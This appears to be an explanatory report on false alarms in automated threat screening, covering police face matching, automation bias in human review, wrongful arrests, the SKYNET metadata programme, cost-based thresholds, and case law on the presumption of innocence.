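These cameras are precise partly because wanted people are fairly common: at least one face in 1,600 belonged to somebody on the list. If the same cameras had been used only to find terrorists, and one passer-by in a million was a terrorist, there would have been three or four correct matches at most among 3.3 million faces. With the same ten false matches, at least seven in ten alerts would have been wrong. A force's 99.5% precision is therefore not evidence that face matching would work equally well for counter-terrorism.

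Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* describes a more recent pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. The force scanned almost half a million faces and announced "just one false alert". That would be a rate of about 0.0002%, close to the earlier one, but Statewatch could not verify it because the force had not released its full evaluation.

The UK government publishes more detailed results from ports. Its table *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists the number of faces scanned, the watchlist's length and the threshold for each deployment. Over three days at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales, one camera scanned 2,038 faces against a list of 1,942 people and produced no alerts. This sample is too small to measure accuracy well. Even if the false positive rate were 0.1%, more than 300 times the Metropolitan Police's figure,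 there would be a 13% chance of no false alerts among 2,038 innocent people.

### How the computer's answer affects the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested for it with faces in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They showed several hundred volunteers pairs of photographs and asked how likely it was that each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the photographs, while others also saw a label saying that a computer or another human had already judged the pair to be the same person or different people.

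The labels moved the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the response scale. The volunteers were no worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, so they were still looking at the faces. But the labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match. A label could lead a volunteer to call a borderline pair a match when they would otherwise have left it undecided.

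Labels attributed to a human had the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, although the volunteers trusted human face matching less. This matters for any procedure that relies on a second opinion, such as British retrospective searches, in which a trained operator confirms a match and passes it to an investigating officer for a second review. If the officer knows what the operator decided, the two reviews are not independent, so their combined error rate is not simply the product of the two. The volunteers were not police officers and no arrest depended on their answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in real investigations.

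Even unbiased reviewers can be wrong, because unfamiliar faces are difficult to compare. White, Dunn, Schmid and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people lists of similar faces that an algorithm had picked from a large passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult targets. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, perhaps because officers seldom find out which of their decisions were wrong. Specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than either group.

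### From a possible match to an arrest

The rules in Britain and New York treat a face match as a lead that needs other evidence. HMICFRS found that some British investigators did not know this and thought a match was itself evidence. According to CaraComp, it also found that officers in some cases relied too heavily on possible matches and did too few further checks. Forces did not always record their searches, and they kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Keeping these photographs exposes more people to future false matches, including people the police arrested once and never charged.

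New York's police department ran about 26,000 face searches, and about 8,700 of them, or a third, skipped a supervisor's check, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). Skipping the check does not make a match wrong, but the department cannot cite supervisor review as a safeguard against error in those searches.

One New York case shows how a wrong match can get past several people. Police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over a public-lewdness incident in Manhattan. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* quotes him as saying that he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, software searched for faces similar to one in a still from surveillance footage, and an examiner chose Williams from the results. The examiner's report carried a warning that he was only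 a "possible match" and that this was "not probable cause to arrest". Investigators then put his photograph among six pictures of Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair, and the victim picked him.

The NYPD says it "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using facial recognition technology", in a statement quoted by ABC7 New York's *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*. In the Williams case, a witness also identified him, but he was in the line-up because software had found that he resembled the man in the footage. A witness who remembers that man is likely to pick the person who looks most like him, whether or not that person is guilty. The identification therefore repeated much of the evidence already in the match. Williams's height was separate evidence, and it suggested that he was not the man.

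*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated possible facial recognition matches as probable cause, the standard for an arrest in the United States. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) describes an innocent man, whom she calls Nick. His arrest cost him $45,000 and led to a court-ordered separation from his daughter. A judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should have been removed was still there afterward.

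CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these known cases without also knowing how many arrests followed a face match, and how many innocent people accepted a plea deal or never learned that software had picked them out.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that British auditors found better compliance with data protection rules for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches. The regulator audited five forces and made 107 recommendations. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* quotes the regulator as saying that "compliance remains inconsistent overall", with gaps in training, senior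 oversight and record-keeping. The audits examined procedures and did not measure how often reviewers reached the wrong answer. Review can still be expected to work better beside a live camera, because the officer there can look at the person, ask their name and check a document within minutes. An investigator working from a CCTV still has only two photographs to compare, and may spend weeks building a case against the wrong man.

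### When review works

Human review is still useful despite these failures. Without it, the 4,800 passengers per million whose alerts EU officers dismissed could all have faced questioning on arrival. Review also lets an agency use a lower threshold than it could tolerate if every alert led straight to a stop.

The benefit depends on reviewers having enough time. Germany's 94,098 matches in seven months come to about 440 a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, that is more than 70 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about nine officers full-time. If the agency has only three, they must spend just over three minutes on each match or leave a backlog as flights land.

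Reviewers also need evidence that the software did not use, such as height, phone location or proof that the suspect was at work in the case of a face match. Comparing the same two photographs again can correct a careless mistake, but it cannot distinguish two people who look alike. If a second reviewer has to compare the faces again, hiding the software's score and the first reviewer's decision would remove the influence that Howard and colleagues measured.

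An officer must also be free to reject an alert. Someone who has to justify every dismissal in writing, but can forward an alert with one click, has an incentive to forward it. Dismissing an alert on an attacker is also a greater career risk than forwarding one on an innocent person, because a superior is more likely to ask who made that mistake. Requiring reasons for both decisions would at least make the work equal.

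Written reasons also allow someone to check the reviewers. If officers dismiss almost no alerts, the software might be excellent, or the officers might be approving whatever it flags. Finding out which requires reading their reasons or testing them. Airports test X-ray operators by inserting images of fictitious weapons into scans of real bags. A screening unit could similarly add alerts it knows to be false, and some it knows to be true, and count how many its officers judge correctly.

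### SKYNET, an early warning

Leaked US National Security Agency slides, published by *The Intercept* in 2015, show what an alert can look like before any such checks. They describe SKYNET, a programme that analysed phone metadata, which records when and where people used their phones and whom they contacted, but not what they said. The software learned from a handful of known al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan, then searched for other phone users who travelled and called in similar ways.

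According to the slides, one version wrongly flagged 0.18% of other users when set to miss half the couriers. Across the 55 million phone users in the data, that would be about 99,000 people before review. A better version wrongly flagged 0.008%, or about 4,400 people. Both rates are uncertain because the agency had so few known couriers for training and testing.

Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, received one of the highest scores, and the slides label him a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, denied it. A journalist who covers militants visits the same cities as their couriers and contacts some of the same people, so the software could track his movements accurately and still misidentify him as a member. A 2016 article in *Ars Technica* suggested that the programme might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes.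 The slides do not establish this, because they describe how the software scored people but not what analysts did with the scores.

### The errors that nobody counts

False negatives are much harder to count than false positives. An agency can examine the people it flagged, but it usually knows nothing more about the people it let through. The Holyhead table shows that none of the 2,038 faces triggered an alert, but not whether any of the 1,942 people on the watchlist were on the ferries. Agencies typically discover a missed terrorist only after an attack or through a separate investigation, and there are too few such cases to calculate a reliable rate.

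Laboratories can measure misses because they know who is in the test. Police can do something similar in the street by putting volunteers on a watchlist and having them walk past the cameras. These tests measure how well the software recognises people who cooperate, but not how well it recognises people who cover their faces. They also can't test whether a rule for screening travel bookings would catch an attacker whose booking looks ordinary.

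Checking a random sample of unflagged people could in principle reveal missed targets, but the sample would have to be impractically large. In the earlier example of 500 million journeys, the system missed 50 targets, or one in every 10 million unflagged journeys. Officers would have to investigate about 10 million travellers, nearly all of them innocent, to expect to find a single missed target.

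Human reviewers also make mistakes, and these are hard to detect. If officers wrongly dismissed one real threat among the 4,800 alerts per million passengers, the Commission would count that person as a false positive, because nobody follows up on dismissed passengers. It is equally hard to detect when the unit forwards an innocent passenger, who may spend months under surveillance without knowing it and so cannot complain. Complaints about the US watchlist likewise come only from people who noticed that something was wrong.

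Most screening agencies publish no error rates, before or after human review, and some may not have the records to calculate them. Computer Weekly reported that Scottish police hold almost no data on their use of retrospective face searches, and an English force cannot count errors from searches it does not log.

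## How many false alarms can be justified to stop one attack?

Even with complete records of false alarms and missed attackers, an agency can't set its threshold until someone decides how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one attacker. A common method is to assign a harm value to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest expected total harm. The false positives counted below are alerts before human review.

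### One trade-off curve

Signal detection theory, developed to interpret radar in the Second World War, describes the choice precisely. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, Scurich, John and Burns apply it to airports. In the model, every traveller has a score. Innocent travellers' scores form a bell curve, and targets' scores form another of the same width with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the groups completely.

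The table applies a score with a d′ of 2 to the earlier example of 500 million journeys, 500 of them by targets.

| Threshold | Innocent travellers flagged | Targets flagged | False positives | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 63% | 99% | 314 million | 5 |
| Low | 16% | 84% | 79 million | 79 |
| High | 1% | 37% | 5 million | 314 |
| Very high | 0.05% | 10% | 240,000 | 452 |

As the threshold drops, each additional target flagged brings more false alarms. Moving from the very high threshold to the high one adds about 35,000 false positives per additional target. The next step down adds about 320,000 per target, and the last adds more than 3 million. Only a better score can flag more targets and fewer innocent travellers at the same time. With a d′ of 3, flagging 1% of innocent travellers would catch 75% of targets instead of 37%.

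### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a particular person is a threat, C<sub>FP</sub> the cost of acting against an innocent person and C<sub>FN</sub> the cost of leaving a real threat alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C<sub>FP</sub>, because it does harm only if the person is innocent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C<sub>FN</sub>. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × C<sub>FN</sub> is larger than (1 − p) × C<sub>FP</sub>, which rearranges to

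> p > C<sub>FP</sub> ÷ (C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) derives the same rule for criminal trials. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) cites a survey that asked judges to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability. Almost a third answered 100%, and over two thirds answered 95% or less.

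The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on how strong the evidence is across all the cases. Requiring a 91% probability of guilt therefore doesn't guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. If 100 defendants each had a 95% probability of guilt, a court using that threshold would convict them all, and about five would be innocent. If each had a 90% probability, it would acquit them all, including about 90 who were guilty.

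The ratio of ten is open to challenge. "Deadly Dilemmas" and a sequel on bail, both discussed in a review on the legal site Jotwell, weigh the risk of punishing innocent people against the serious crimes a stricter policy might have prevented.

For a brief extra check at an airport, however, a missed attack is worse than a false alarm. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the check is justified when an alert has more than a 1 in 10,001 chance of being correct, or about 0.01%. The hypothetical airline system's alerts have a precision of 0.09%, about nine times that threshold.

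To place the threshold on the curve, Scurich and colleagues use a version of the rule that includes the base rate:

> likelihood ratio at the threshold = (C<sub>FP</sub> ÷ C<sub>FN</sub>) × (innocent people ÷ threats)

With a million innocent travellers per target, the agency should flag only scores that are at least 100 times (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000) as common among targets as among innocent travellers. That is the very high threshold in the table, with about 5,000 false positives for each target flagged. The average is below 10,000 because the cost ratio sets the limit for the weakest alert, and most alerts are stronger. This threshold misses 452 of the 500 targets, but catching more of them with the same score would produce more than 10,000 false alarms for each additional target.

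### Why the consequence matters

Elena's alert led to an hour of questioning. If that is 100 times as bad as a brief check, and a missed attack is still 10,000 times as bad, the precision needed to justify questioning rises to 100 ÷ 10,100, or about 1%. If a long flight ban is 5,000 times as bad as a brief check, the precision needed is 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an agency has to decide what an alert will lead to before it chooses a threshold. The airline system's precision of 0.09% would justify a look at a passport. After the independent document check described earlier, precision rises to 7.5%, which is enough for questioning but not for a ban.

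*On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 1996) argues that accusations outside criminal courts may not need to be proved beyond reasonable doubt. That standard exists partly because a convicted person may go to prison. When an employer or a school accuses someone of misconduct, prison is not at stake, so a lower probability may be enough, although people often assume otherwise.

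The simple rule also assumes that acting on an alert prevents the attack. If the extra check exposes only half of the attackers it examines, the benefit halves and the threshold doubles to about 0.02%. Kaplow argues in *Burden of Proof* that the strength of evidence a legal system demands changes how people behave. Demanding less evidence may deter more wrongdoing, but it also discourages harmless conduct that might look suspicious. In screening, the count of false positives omits innocent people who give up a trip to avoid being questioned.

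### Random selection and the TSA

Scurich and colleagues study how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport security, decides which unvetted passengers may use a quicker lane with lighter checks. They use "false positive" for a risky passenger whom the agency sends to the quick lane, which this report would call a false negative. They had no data on the TSA's real risk scores, so they calculated results for scores of varying quality.

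If half the passengers are low-risk and both errors are equally bad, a score with a d′ of 1 misclassifies 31% of each group at the best threshold. The figure falls to 16% for a d′ of 2 and 7% for a d′ of 3, and reaching 1% requires a d′ above 4.5. Published d′ values include 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces and 1.5 to 2.7 for polygraphs. A strict limit on one error makes the other very common. If the agency lets only 1% of the riskier passengers into the quick lane, a score with a d′ of 1 keeps about 90% of low-risk passengers out of it.

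The researchers expected the TSA to use a fixed cut-off, but its experts told them that it selects passengers partly by chance. A better score makes the quick lane more likely without guaranteeing it, so an attacker can't count on lighter checks. The randomness also makes classification less accurate, and this does more harm when the score is more informative (a higher d′). A moderate amount of randomness raised the expected loss from errors by about 30% for a d′ of 1, nearly doubled it for a d′ of 2 and tripled it for a d′ of 3. The study did not measure how many attackers random selection deters, so it cannot show whether the added loss is worthwhile.

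### Ranking suspects when surveillance is scarce

Following someone takes far more work than an extra check, which takes minutes. Phillips and Pohl, in *Terrorism Watch Lists, Suspect Ranking and Decision-Making Biases*, estimate that following one person for 24 hours takes three teams of five agents. Britain's terrorism watchlist had more than 20,000 names when they wrote, and up to 3,000 of those people were of very serious concern. Following all 3,000 for 24 hours would take 45,000 agents.

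An agency with 600 agents for this work could follow 40 people. It would have to rank its suspects and follow the top 40, so the fortieth person's risk would become the threshold, regardless of the one the cost rule gave. A false positive among those 40 would also occupy agents who could have been following someone dangerous.

The ranking should reflect both the probability of an attack and the harm that surveillance could prevent. A suspect with a 2% chance of killing 100 people represents two expected deaths, while one with a 10% chance of killing five represents half a death. Real estimates will rarely be that exact. The FBI, for example, investigated Omar Mateen for ten months, found no evidence of an imminent threat and closed the file. His name came off the watchlist in 2014, and he killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando two years later.

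Phillips and Pohl mainly examine how investigators' judgement may distort a ranking of suspects. They draw on prospect theory, which holds that people choosing under risk tend to give too much weight to unlikely outcomes and too little to likely ones. Investigators may also compare each suspect with the attacker they remember best, and so overlook someone dangerous who looks different. After a failure, they may take more risks and rely more on intuition. The paper applies findings from other settings and does not test investigators. It proposes two inexpensive remedies, which are written criteria and a review of each ranking by a different team.

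### Who bears the cost

The cost rule adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. A thousand ten-minute checks count the same whether 1,000 travellers each have one or 20 travellers each have 50. Those 20 are likely to be people with an unlucky name, like Elena, or residents of heavily policed areas.

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, cite a similar objection about trials, that using profiles as evidence unfairly raises the risk of false conviction for innocent people who fit them. A firm limit on repeated checks would protect people better than counting each check as worse than the last, because if a missed attack would be harmful enough, even the fiftieth check on the same person will look worthwhile. For example, a rule could bar officers from stopping a traveller again on a match they have already cleared. *Trial by Statistics* takes a comparable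 approach to verdicts, combining the usual aim of the best expected outcome with fairness constraints. Random selection can also help by spreading some of the checks to people who would otherwise never face one.

### When one catastrophe outweighs everything

A ratio of 10,000 is modest for a deadly attack. If we count only lost time, a death that takes 40 years of life equals 2.1 million ten-minute checks. At that ratio, the probability of a threat needed to justify a check falls below the airline example's base rate of one in a million, so the rule would justify checking every traveller, with or without an alert. Airports already do this with metal detectors and baggage scanners.

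The same arithmetic can also support much heavier measures. An attack that kills 200 people destroys about 70 million hours of life. If questioning always prevented such an attack, the rule would justify questioning every traveller for an hour if more than one in 70 million was about to commit one. On the curve in the table, raising the cost ratio from 10,000 to a million lowers the best threshold from "very high" to "low" and increases false positives from 240,000 to 79 million. Nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe precisely enough to rule out either ratio.

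Most people on a terrorism list are not about to attack, and many checks would not stop them if they were, so the calculation should weight the harm of an attack by the chance that a check would prevent it. The agency should also compare screening with other uses of the money, since investigating known suspects may save more lives for the same sum. These corrections narrow the range of false alarms that could be justified, but they don't produce a single answer. If a large enough disaster could justify almost any intrusion, the limits on what officers may do to a flagged person have to come from outside the calculation.

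### Can statistics alone justify treating someone as guilty?

Some philosophers think a high probability can be the wrong kind of reason for holding someone liable. Thomson imagines that a weaving taxi forces a Mrs Smith off the road at night. She cannot see its colour, but Red Cab operated six out of ten taxis in town. The probability that Red Cab was responsible is therefore 60%, and a civil court requires only more than 50%, yet most people feel uneasy about making the company pay.

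Thomson's explanation is that the 60% figure has no causal connection to the accident. If a witness said the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why the witness thought so. Without such a connection, a verdict against Red Cab would be true only by luck, even if Red Cab was responsible. Thomson accepts that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics, and she does not object to statistical evidence as such. A company's skewed hiring figures, for example, can be evidence of an intention to discriminate that explains both the figures and the rejection of a particular applicant.

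The test separates face matches from data such as age and birthplace. A traveller's face produces the camera image, so a face match is causally connected to who the person is, but a plot does not cause anyone to have a particular age or birthplace. Elena's booking falls between these cases because a one-way ticket bought in cash could be explained by a planned attack or by a visit to a sick mother.

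Other philosophers describe what is missing differently. In *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, Gardiner proposes that proof means ruling out the relevant ways of being wrong, rather than reaching a certain probability. One way of being wrong about Elena is to confuse her with someone who has the same name, which a full date of birth can rule out but a higher match score cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Moss argues that a criminal conviction requires knowledge, which statistics about a group may not provide however high the probability.

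The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replies that all evidence is probabilistic. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, he defends the use of generalisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who argue that every kind of evidence puts the defendant in a class of people. A court that believes an eyewitness, for example, relies on how often such witnesses are right. In comments published by the University of Virginia School of Law, Schauer adds that "sometimes weak evidence is good enough".

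Thomson had already answered a version of this reply. She grants that confidence in a causal link may rest on statistics, and says that a court can be more or less sure of the link. Schauer's point therefore refutes the claim that statistical evidence is inferior because it is uncertain, but it doesn't refute Thomson's requirement of a causal link. US courts don't consistently require such a link. Some appeal courts have upheld convictions that rested on a DNA database match alone, and Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, deny that US law has any general aversion to statistical proof.

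The value of statistical evidence also depends on what it is supposed to prove. In a well-known puzzle, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid, so a spectator picked at random is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher. Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, objects that a court must decide whether the defendant made one particular fraudulent entry, and the probability that the defendant made any given entry is only one in 1,000. He concedes that this objection does not resolve cases like Mrs Smith's, where the act is clear and only the culprit is unknown.

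Di Bello and colleagues draw a related distinction between how likely someone is to commit burglaries and how likely they are to have committed a particular one. If people with earlier convictions commit 80% of burglaries in an area but make up 1% of its population, a record makes it much more likely that someone commits burglaries. But its bearing on one particular burglary is unknown, because daytime break-ins by skilled lock-pickers, for example, may be committed by quite different people. They suggest that this partly explains why profiles are more acceptable in bail decisions, which concern the risk of any future offence. A critic could answer that the general figure is still the best available estimate for the particular crime. On either view, a profile is better suited to choosing whom to check than to proving what someone did.

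These objections barely apply to a ten-minute check, since an agency that checks someone isn't declaring them guilty. They apply much more strongly when an agency bars someone from flying for years because of a profile. The rule that weighs the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed attacks could support such a ban if a missed attack were considered bad enough, but Thomson and Gardiner give reasons to require evidence about that person first.

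### Who should set the threshold?

Scurich and colleagues call the acceptable trade-off between errors "an inherently subjective value judgment". Engineers can measure how detection trades off against false alarms, but their training gives them no special authority to decide which balance is acceptable. Technical defaults can hide that choice. In a worked example for government staff, the researchers select the cut-off that maximises the sum of the share of targets detected and the share of non-targets cleared, giving 70% detection and a false positive rate of 18.3%. With one target per million travellers, that method minimises the total harm from errors only if a missed target is a million times as bad as a false alarm.

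Agencies know the threats and the workload but, like their officers, they risk more blame for a missed attack than for false alarms. An agency left to itself is therefore likely to set the threshold too low. It may also move the threshold for convenience. Scurich and colleagues note that officials may adjust a threshold to suit passenger numbers and staffing. British police chiefs abandoned their higher threshold for face searches after forces complained of losing leads.

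Ministers answer to parliament, but they too face more blame for an attack than for thousands of needless checks. Legislators can debate the trade-off in public and bind future governments, though they can't sensibly write a score such as 0.6 into law, because its meaning changes whenever the software does. They could instead set a minimum precision for each consequence of an alert. For example, a law might forbid officers to question anyone for an hour because of a type of alert that has proved right in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The agency would choose a score that meets the requirement, engineers would test it, and a minister would answer for the result. Attackers could not learn from the published minimum which features trigger an alert. But the agency would have to record what happened after each alert, which many agencies do not do.

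## Does flagging someone breach the presumption of innocence?

The answer depends on how broadly the presumption is interpreted. On a narrow reading, it is a rule of proof for people charged with a crime, so an alert cannot breach it. A middle reading adds some protection for a person's reputation against official suspicion. A wide reading also applies the presumption to policing and surveillance, including what officials do to people they never charge.

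The cases of three innocent people help show where the readings disagree. Border officers questioned Elena for an hour because of a name match. Tomas Berg, an invented engineer, has been on a terrorism watchlist for eight years because an informant confused him with somebody else. Officers search him whenever he flies, but nobody has charged him. Police arrested Trevis Williams, a real man from New York, after software matched his face to CCTV footage and the victim picked out his photograph.

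### A rule of proof for people charged with a crime

The European Court of Human Rights decides for itself what counts as a criminal charge. If national law settled the question, a government could avoid the presumption of innocence by calling a prosecution something else. According to *Right to a Fair Trial*, the court starts from the national definition but also includes other proceedings that in fact lead to punishment. In *Engel v. the Netherlands* (1976), it considered how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is and how severe the penalty could be.

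In *Deweer v. Belgium* (1980), the European Court of Human Rights held that a charge begins when an authority officially notifies someone of an allegation that they have committed an offence, or earlier if steps taken because of a suspicion substantially affect the person's situation. An arrest can be enough. In *Allenet de Ribemont v. France* (1995), the court treated a man arrested over a politician's murder as charged, even though no judge had yet formally charged him, because he was in custody as part of the murder investigation.

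If police in Vienna had arrested Williams, Article 6(2) of the Convention would therefore have protected him from that day on. Elena would be protected only if the officers came to suspect her of a particular offence and questioned her about it. Tomas may never be protected, because a watchlist entry contains no allegation for a court to decide, however much it affects his life.

The US Supreme Court has read the presumption more narrowly still. In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), people awaiting trial in a federal jail in Manhattan challenged its conditions, including two beds in rooms built for one and body-cavity searches after visits. The appeal court had reasoned that a jail needs compelling reasons to impose such burdens on people presumed innocent, but the Supreme Court reversed. It described the presumption as a doctrine that assigns the burden of proof at a criminal trial and may also remind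 jurors to ignore any suspicion raised by the arrest. The majority held that the presumption has no bearing on a detainee's rights before trial.

The detainees still had other constitutional rights. The jail could not punish them before conviction, and its searches had to be reasonable, but the majority found that restrictions reasonably related to security were not punishment. The inspections had caught only one person smuggling, which the majority suggested might show how well they deterred others. Supporters of passenger screening can defend a low yield the same way, and the claim is just as hard to test at an airport. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that before conviction everyone is entitled to a presumption that they have not committed a crime and do not intend to commit one soon. The presumption about intentions would apply to almost everything that threat screening does.

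In *Surveillance Technologies, Wrongful Criminalisation, and the Presumption of Innocence* (2016), the philosopher Hadjimatheou explains why some legal theorists want to keep the presumption this narrow. Courts will not relax it just to convict a few more guilty people. But many people would reasonably accept more cameras, or more names in a police database, for a moderate gain in security. If the presumption covered these measures too, people might get used to making exceptions to it, and the exceptions could spread to trials. Critics who say that cameras breach the presumption may also lead the public to think that cameras cause wrongful convictions.

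On the narrow reading, however, Tomas oddly has less protection than if a jury had acquitted him of terrorism. Article 6(2) would limit what officials could say about him after an acquittal, but he has no acquittal to rely on because nobody has accused him of anything.

### Protecting reputation against official suspicion

In *Allenet de Ribemont*, senior police officers said at a press conference that an arrested man was one of the instigators of a murder. The court found that this breached the presumption of innocence because it encouraged the public to believe him guilty and prejudged what the judges had to decide. The case supports a middle reading, in which the presumption also limits what police officers and ministers may say about a suspect.

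In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights extended the concern about the presumption of innocence to stored data. Police in Sheffield had arrested S., an 11-year-old boy, for attempted robbery and Michael Marper for harassing his partner. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper. The police kept both people's fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles, which British law allowed them to do indefinitely.

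The judges unanimously found that the UK had breached Article 8, the right to respect for private life. They objected that the power to keep people's data was blanket and indiscriminate, since it applied whatever the suspected offence or the suspect's age, and had no time limit. Stigma particularly concerned them, because the police treated people "entitled to the presumption of innocence" in the same way as convicts. But they accepted that keeping someone's data is not the same as voicing a suspicion. They therefore treated the presumption as one reason why the intrusion on privacy was excessive, rather than as a separate right that the UK had breached.

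In *S. and Marper*, the court also relied on a rule that officials may not voice suspicions about a person's innocence after an acquittal. Two later cases, both about compensation for overturned convictions, changed how far the presumption protects people once proceedings end.

In *Allen v. the United Kingdom* (2013), a mother had served a sentence for the manslaughter of her baby son. An appeal court quashed the conviction because new medical evidence might have led the jury to a different verdict, but the government refused her compensation. The European Court held that the presumption continues after a case ends, to stop officials from treating people whom a court has cleared as guilty. To invoke it, a person must show a link between the criminal case and the later proceedings, for example because the later court has to examine the verdict or the evidence. Allen's claim had that link,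 but she lost because the British courts had refused her compensation without suggesting that she was guilty.

Since Parliament tightened the test in 2014, claimants in England and Wales have received compensation only if a new fact shows beyond reasonable doubt that they did not commit the offence. Sam Hallam, convicted of murder, and Victor Nealon, convicted of attempted rape, had their convictions quashed but failed this test. They argued that it made them prove their innocence. In *Case of Nealon and Hallam v. the United Kingdom* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights rejected their argument by 12 votes to 5. The court also stopped giving acquitted people more protection than people whose cases had been discontinued. It now asks in both situations whether an official's decision or reasoning imputes criminal guilt, meaning that it reflects an opinion that the person is guilty to the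 criminal standard of proof. The court held that refusing compensation because a new fact does not prove innocence beyond reasonable doubt does not impute guilt in this sense.

Graham (2024), in *A Constitutional Clash Averted*, calls the decision a long-awaited clarification and notes that British courts had been hostile to the earlier rulings. The five dissenters paid more attention to how the scheme worked in practice. They called the test "virtually insurmountable" and pointed out that the scheme had refused more than 93% of applicants, according to the *Statement on Sam Hallam & Victor Nealon* by JUSTICE, a UK law reform charity.

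*Nealon and Hallam* makes the middle reading less useful against watchlists, because an agency can list Tomas on suspicion without expressing an opinion that he is guilty. The privacy ruling in *S. and Marper* helps him more. If the agency has kept him on the list for eight years without reviewing the evidence, under the same rules as for convicted terrorists, it has done much of what the judges objected to. The comparison isn't exact, because somebody presumably assessed Tomas before listing him, whereas the British police kept DNA from almost everyone they arrested. The agency would have a much better defence if it reviewed his entry regularly and deleted it once the grounds for it no longer held.

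The middle reading protects Elena little. Other passengers may stare when officers take her aside, but the officers have not declared her guilty of anything. It protects Williams more, because the police may announce that they have arrested a suspect but not that they have caught the culprit. If the case ends without a conviction, he can also object to their keeping his photograph forever. British police forces harmed unconvicted people in this way by keeping custody photographs they should have deleted.

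### Applying the presumption to policing

Supporters of the wide reading argue that the state now does things to people before charging them that it once did only afterwards. Galli describes a grey area in which people fit no category of criminal law but already face measures with consequences like those of a criminal case. *Rethinking Procedural Safeguards in the Digital Age* calls such people "pre-suspects". Galli connects these measures to the counter-terrorism laws passed since September 2001. Governments thought an attack could kill so many people that they could not keep ordinary safeguards, and powers introduced for terrorism later spread to other crimes. EU legislators took up part of this concern when they invoked the presumption in the AI Act.

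Galli argues that the presumption works together with privacy, protection from discrimination and the defendant's right to contest the case on equal terms, and that data-driven policing weakens all of them. Galli wants a human to make every final decision, and holds that a prediction alone should never be enough to start a criminal investigation. This rule would let an officer compare Elena's date of birth with the police file, but not open a file on her because she fitted a profile. The rule is harder to apply to an hour of questioning, which could be a long check or the start of an investigation. Galli concludes that the damage depends on how governments design these systems, and does not claim that every alert breaches the presumption.

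Blount, in *Applying the Presumption of Innocence to Policing with AI*, makes three arguments about software that predicts crime:

- Police databases often record an arrest but not how the case ended. Software trained on them gives an acquitted person's arrest the same weight as a convicted person's, and officers who rely on the result treat a cleared person as guilty.
- Police officers can prejudge a case by what they do as well as by what they say, for example when they arrest someone in front of bystanders.
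- Building a profile of likely offenders resembles investigating a crime. The only thing missing is the crime itself, and without a crime there is no charge to trigger the usual protections.

The argument about records identifies a specific fault that police could fix. If Williams's arrest stays in the data without its outcome, one false match could raise his risk score for years. But the argument overstates existing law. Blount reads *S. and Marper* as holding that keeping an acquitted person's DNA treats them as guilty, but the judges did not go that far and ruled on privacy. Since *Nealon and Hallam*, a lawyer would also have to show that a risk score imputes guilt for the old offence, and officials could reply that it only estimates future risk.

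The case law also weighs against the other two arguments. An arrest in the street expresses only suspicion, which the court does not treat as a declaration of guilt. Classifying profiling as an investigation would not help much either, because even an ordinary investigation falls outside Article 6(2) until it substantially affects a particular suspect. Blount is more persuasive about how the law should change. If police act earlier, protections that start with a charge cover a smaller share of their work.

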